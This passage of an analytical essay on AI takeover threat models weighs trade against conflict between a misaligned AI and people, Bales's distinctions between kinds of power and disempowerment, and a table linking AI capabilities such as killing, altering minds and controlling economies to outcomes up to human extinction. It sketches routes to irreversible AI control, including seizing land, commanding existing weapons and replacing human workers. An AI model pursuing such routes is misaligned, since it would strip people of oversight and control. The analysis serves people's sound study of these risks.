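People who doubt that AI would attempt a violent takeover often point out that trade is usually cheaper than war. An AI that wanted paperclips could buy an enormous number of them by selling its services. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar point about countries, which often trade for the products of each other's work because war is costly even for the winner. If an AI attacked people, they would probably try to shut it down, and they could use other AI systems to help. In a world with many powerful systems, some might side with people.

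*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a greedy, misaligned AI that is stronger than people and decides whether to trade with them or rob them. Even this AI takes only part of what people make. People can also threaten to produce only what they need to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing.

For example, suppose people can produce 100 units of goods a year and need 40 to survive. An AI that stole the other 60 would gain 60 units once, but people would produce only 40 the next year. If it paid them 20 units in advance for the same 60, it would gain 40 every year. After two years it would have gained 80 rather than 60, so a patient AI would do better by paying. It has to pay first, because otherwise people would expect it to take the goods without paying. This extension of the model draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa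 before colonial rule. Villagers there kept little worth plundering, so traders strong enough to rob them paid in advance for goods that the villagers delivered later.

In the model, the worst outcome requires three conditions at once, including that people cannot leave. Escape would be realistic if the AI controlled one region or market, but much less so if it controlled the whole planet.

The threat to stop working also loses its force if the AI doesn't need what people make. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain in which people can influence AI by supplying things such as labour and chips and by harming its interests. As AI became more capable, people would probably have less to offer once machines could do their work, and would be less able to harm AI's interests once it controlled the weapons.

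Suppose trade with people is worth $5 trillion a year to AI systems, and the land people occupy would be worth $1 trillion a year to AI-run industry. The AI systems would gain more from trading with people than from taking their land. But if the industry and the value of the land both doubled every year, the land would be worth $8 trillion a year after three years. The AI systems might then seize it unless doing so would cause them large losses.

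People might always have something to sell. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* cites the view of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that people's care for each other gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Someone may well prefer a human nurse or actor, but this mostly lets people sell to each other. It wouldn't help them bargain with an AI that didn't want those services. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

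Having many AI systems might not make trade better at keeping the peace either. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country depends less on peace with any one partner. Many AI systems might give people more possible allies, but the systems could also trade with each other, which might make trade with people less valuable to them.

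The trade argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI would start a war while it still depended on people, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control. An AI that traded honestly for decades might come to own most of the economy, or make governments so dependent on it that they had to accept its terms. People would have lost control without a conquest if they later wanted it back and couldn't get it.

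### Gaining power without taking it from people

Bales argues that many accounts of takeover confuse two meanings of "power" when they assume that people must lose power if AI systems gain it. "Power-to" is the ability to do a wide range of things, and "power-over" is the ability to make somebody do what they otherwise wouldn't. The usual argument for why AI would seek power is about power-to, since money and technology are useful for many goals. But one party can gain power-to without anybody losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich while her patients become healthier and more able to do what they want.

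Even power-over doesn't always disempower people. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

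People might live comfortably and do as they liked from day to day while AI systems made every important decision about the future. Bales imagines AI systems spreading across the galaxy while people keep control of the Earth. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they had some small concern for people, or because people had weapons so destructive that attacking them wasn't worth the risk. People would still have a flourishing civilisation but no influence over nearly everything else. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. It would still differ greatly from AI ruling the Earth, because people would decide what happened to themselves.

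AI would have a reason to control people only if it still wanted their labour or feared their resistance, and it would also have to be strong enough to do so. Bales calls the range of ability where both conditions hold a "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones might have little reason to. He doesn't know whether the zone exists. AI that improved gradually might pass through it, but any system strong enough to overpower people might already be too strong to need them.

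Even a system with no reason to control people could take the resources they live on if its goals were large enough. Bales concludes that if AI systems are as capable and ambitious as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, the argument that they would disempower humans is fairly strong. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical that takeover will happen.

### Large changes that leave people in control

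Enormous physical change can happen without any change in who governs. In 1980 Shenzhen, in southern China, was mostly villages, farmland and small towns. By 2020 it had more than 17 million people, and the Chinese Communist Party had been in power throughout.

An automated economy could transform many more places even faster and remain under human control. If its output doubled every year for six years, it would be 64 times as large, and people might not recognise the landscape. But as long as they could still order the machines to stop and be obeyed, AI wouldn't have taken over, so output figures alone couldn't show whether a takeover had happened. A larger economy would give an AI more to seize, though, which might make a later takeover more dangerous.

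### What each outcome requires

The table below shows how each form of power that AI systems might have relates to the four outcomes. "Sufficient" means that enough of this power could bring about the outcome without the other forms, "required" means that the outcome couldn't happen without it, and "helpful" means neither. The marks describe what would follow if AI had each power, though some of these powers may be impossible.

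| Outcome | Automated industry | Killing | Using up matter and habitat | Altering minds | Controlling or disrupting economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | Helpful | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Control of governments and armed forces | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Sufficient | Helpful |
| Control that people cannot reverse | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Sufficient if permanent | Helpful |
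| Human extinction with the AI systems surviving | Required | Sufficient with industry | Sufficient with industry | Helpful | Helpful |

AI systems would not need any form of power to control governments and armed forces, because they could take command of weapons and institutions people had already built. Altering minds could be enough only if AI influenced officials far more than the persuasion experiments have shown, and control would be irreversible only if that influence lasted.

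An AI that could kill on a large scale might not be able to control governments by threatening them with a deadly disease, because threats often fail to produce obedience. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons during the Vietnam War and still couldn't make North Vietnam accept its terms. A government would also have to believe that obeying would keep its people safe. Threats to destroy farmland or water supplies would have the same problem.

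Wealth has sometimes turned into political control, but usually with help from soldiers. The East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, after its army had won the battles of Plassey and Buxar. An AI that ran most of an economy could make people afraid to switch it off. But as long as they controlled the police and the army, they could gradually build replacements while the old system kept running. To stop them, the AI would also need force or influence over their minds.

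Automated industry is the hardest power to place in the row for irreversible control. If an AI depended on human workers, they could strike and might win back control, and even a small chance of this each year adds up to a large one over a long enough time. The AI wouldn't need machines to replace them on the day it took over, but it probably would eventually, unless people had permanently lost the wish to resist.

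To survive human extinction, AI systems would need some automated industry, because no people would be left to maintain the computers. Unlike Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, that industry wouldn't have to be able to grow.
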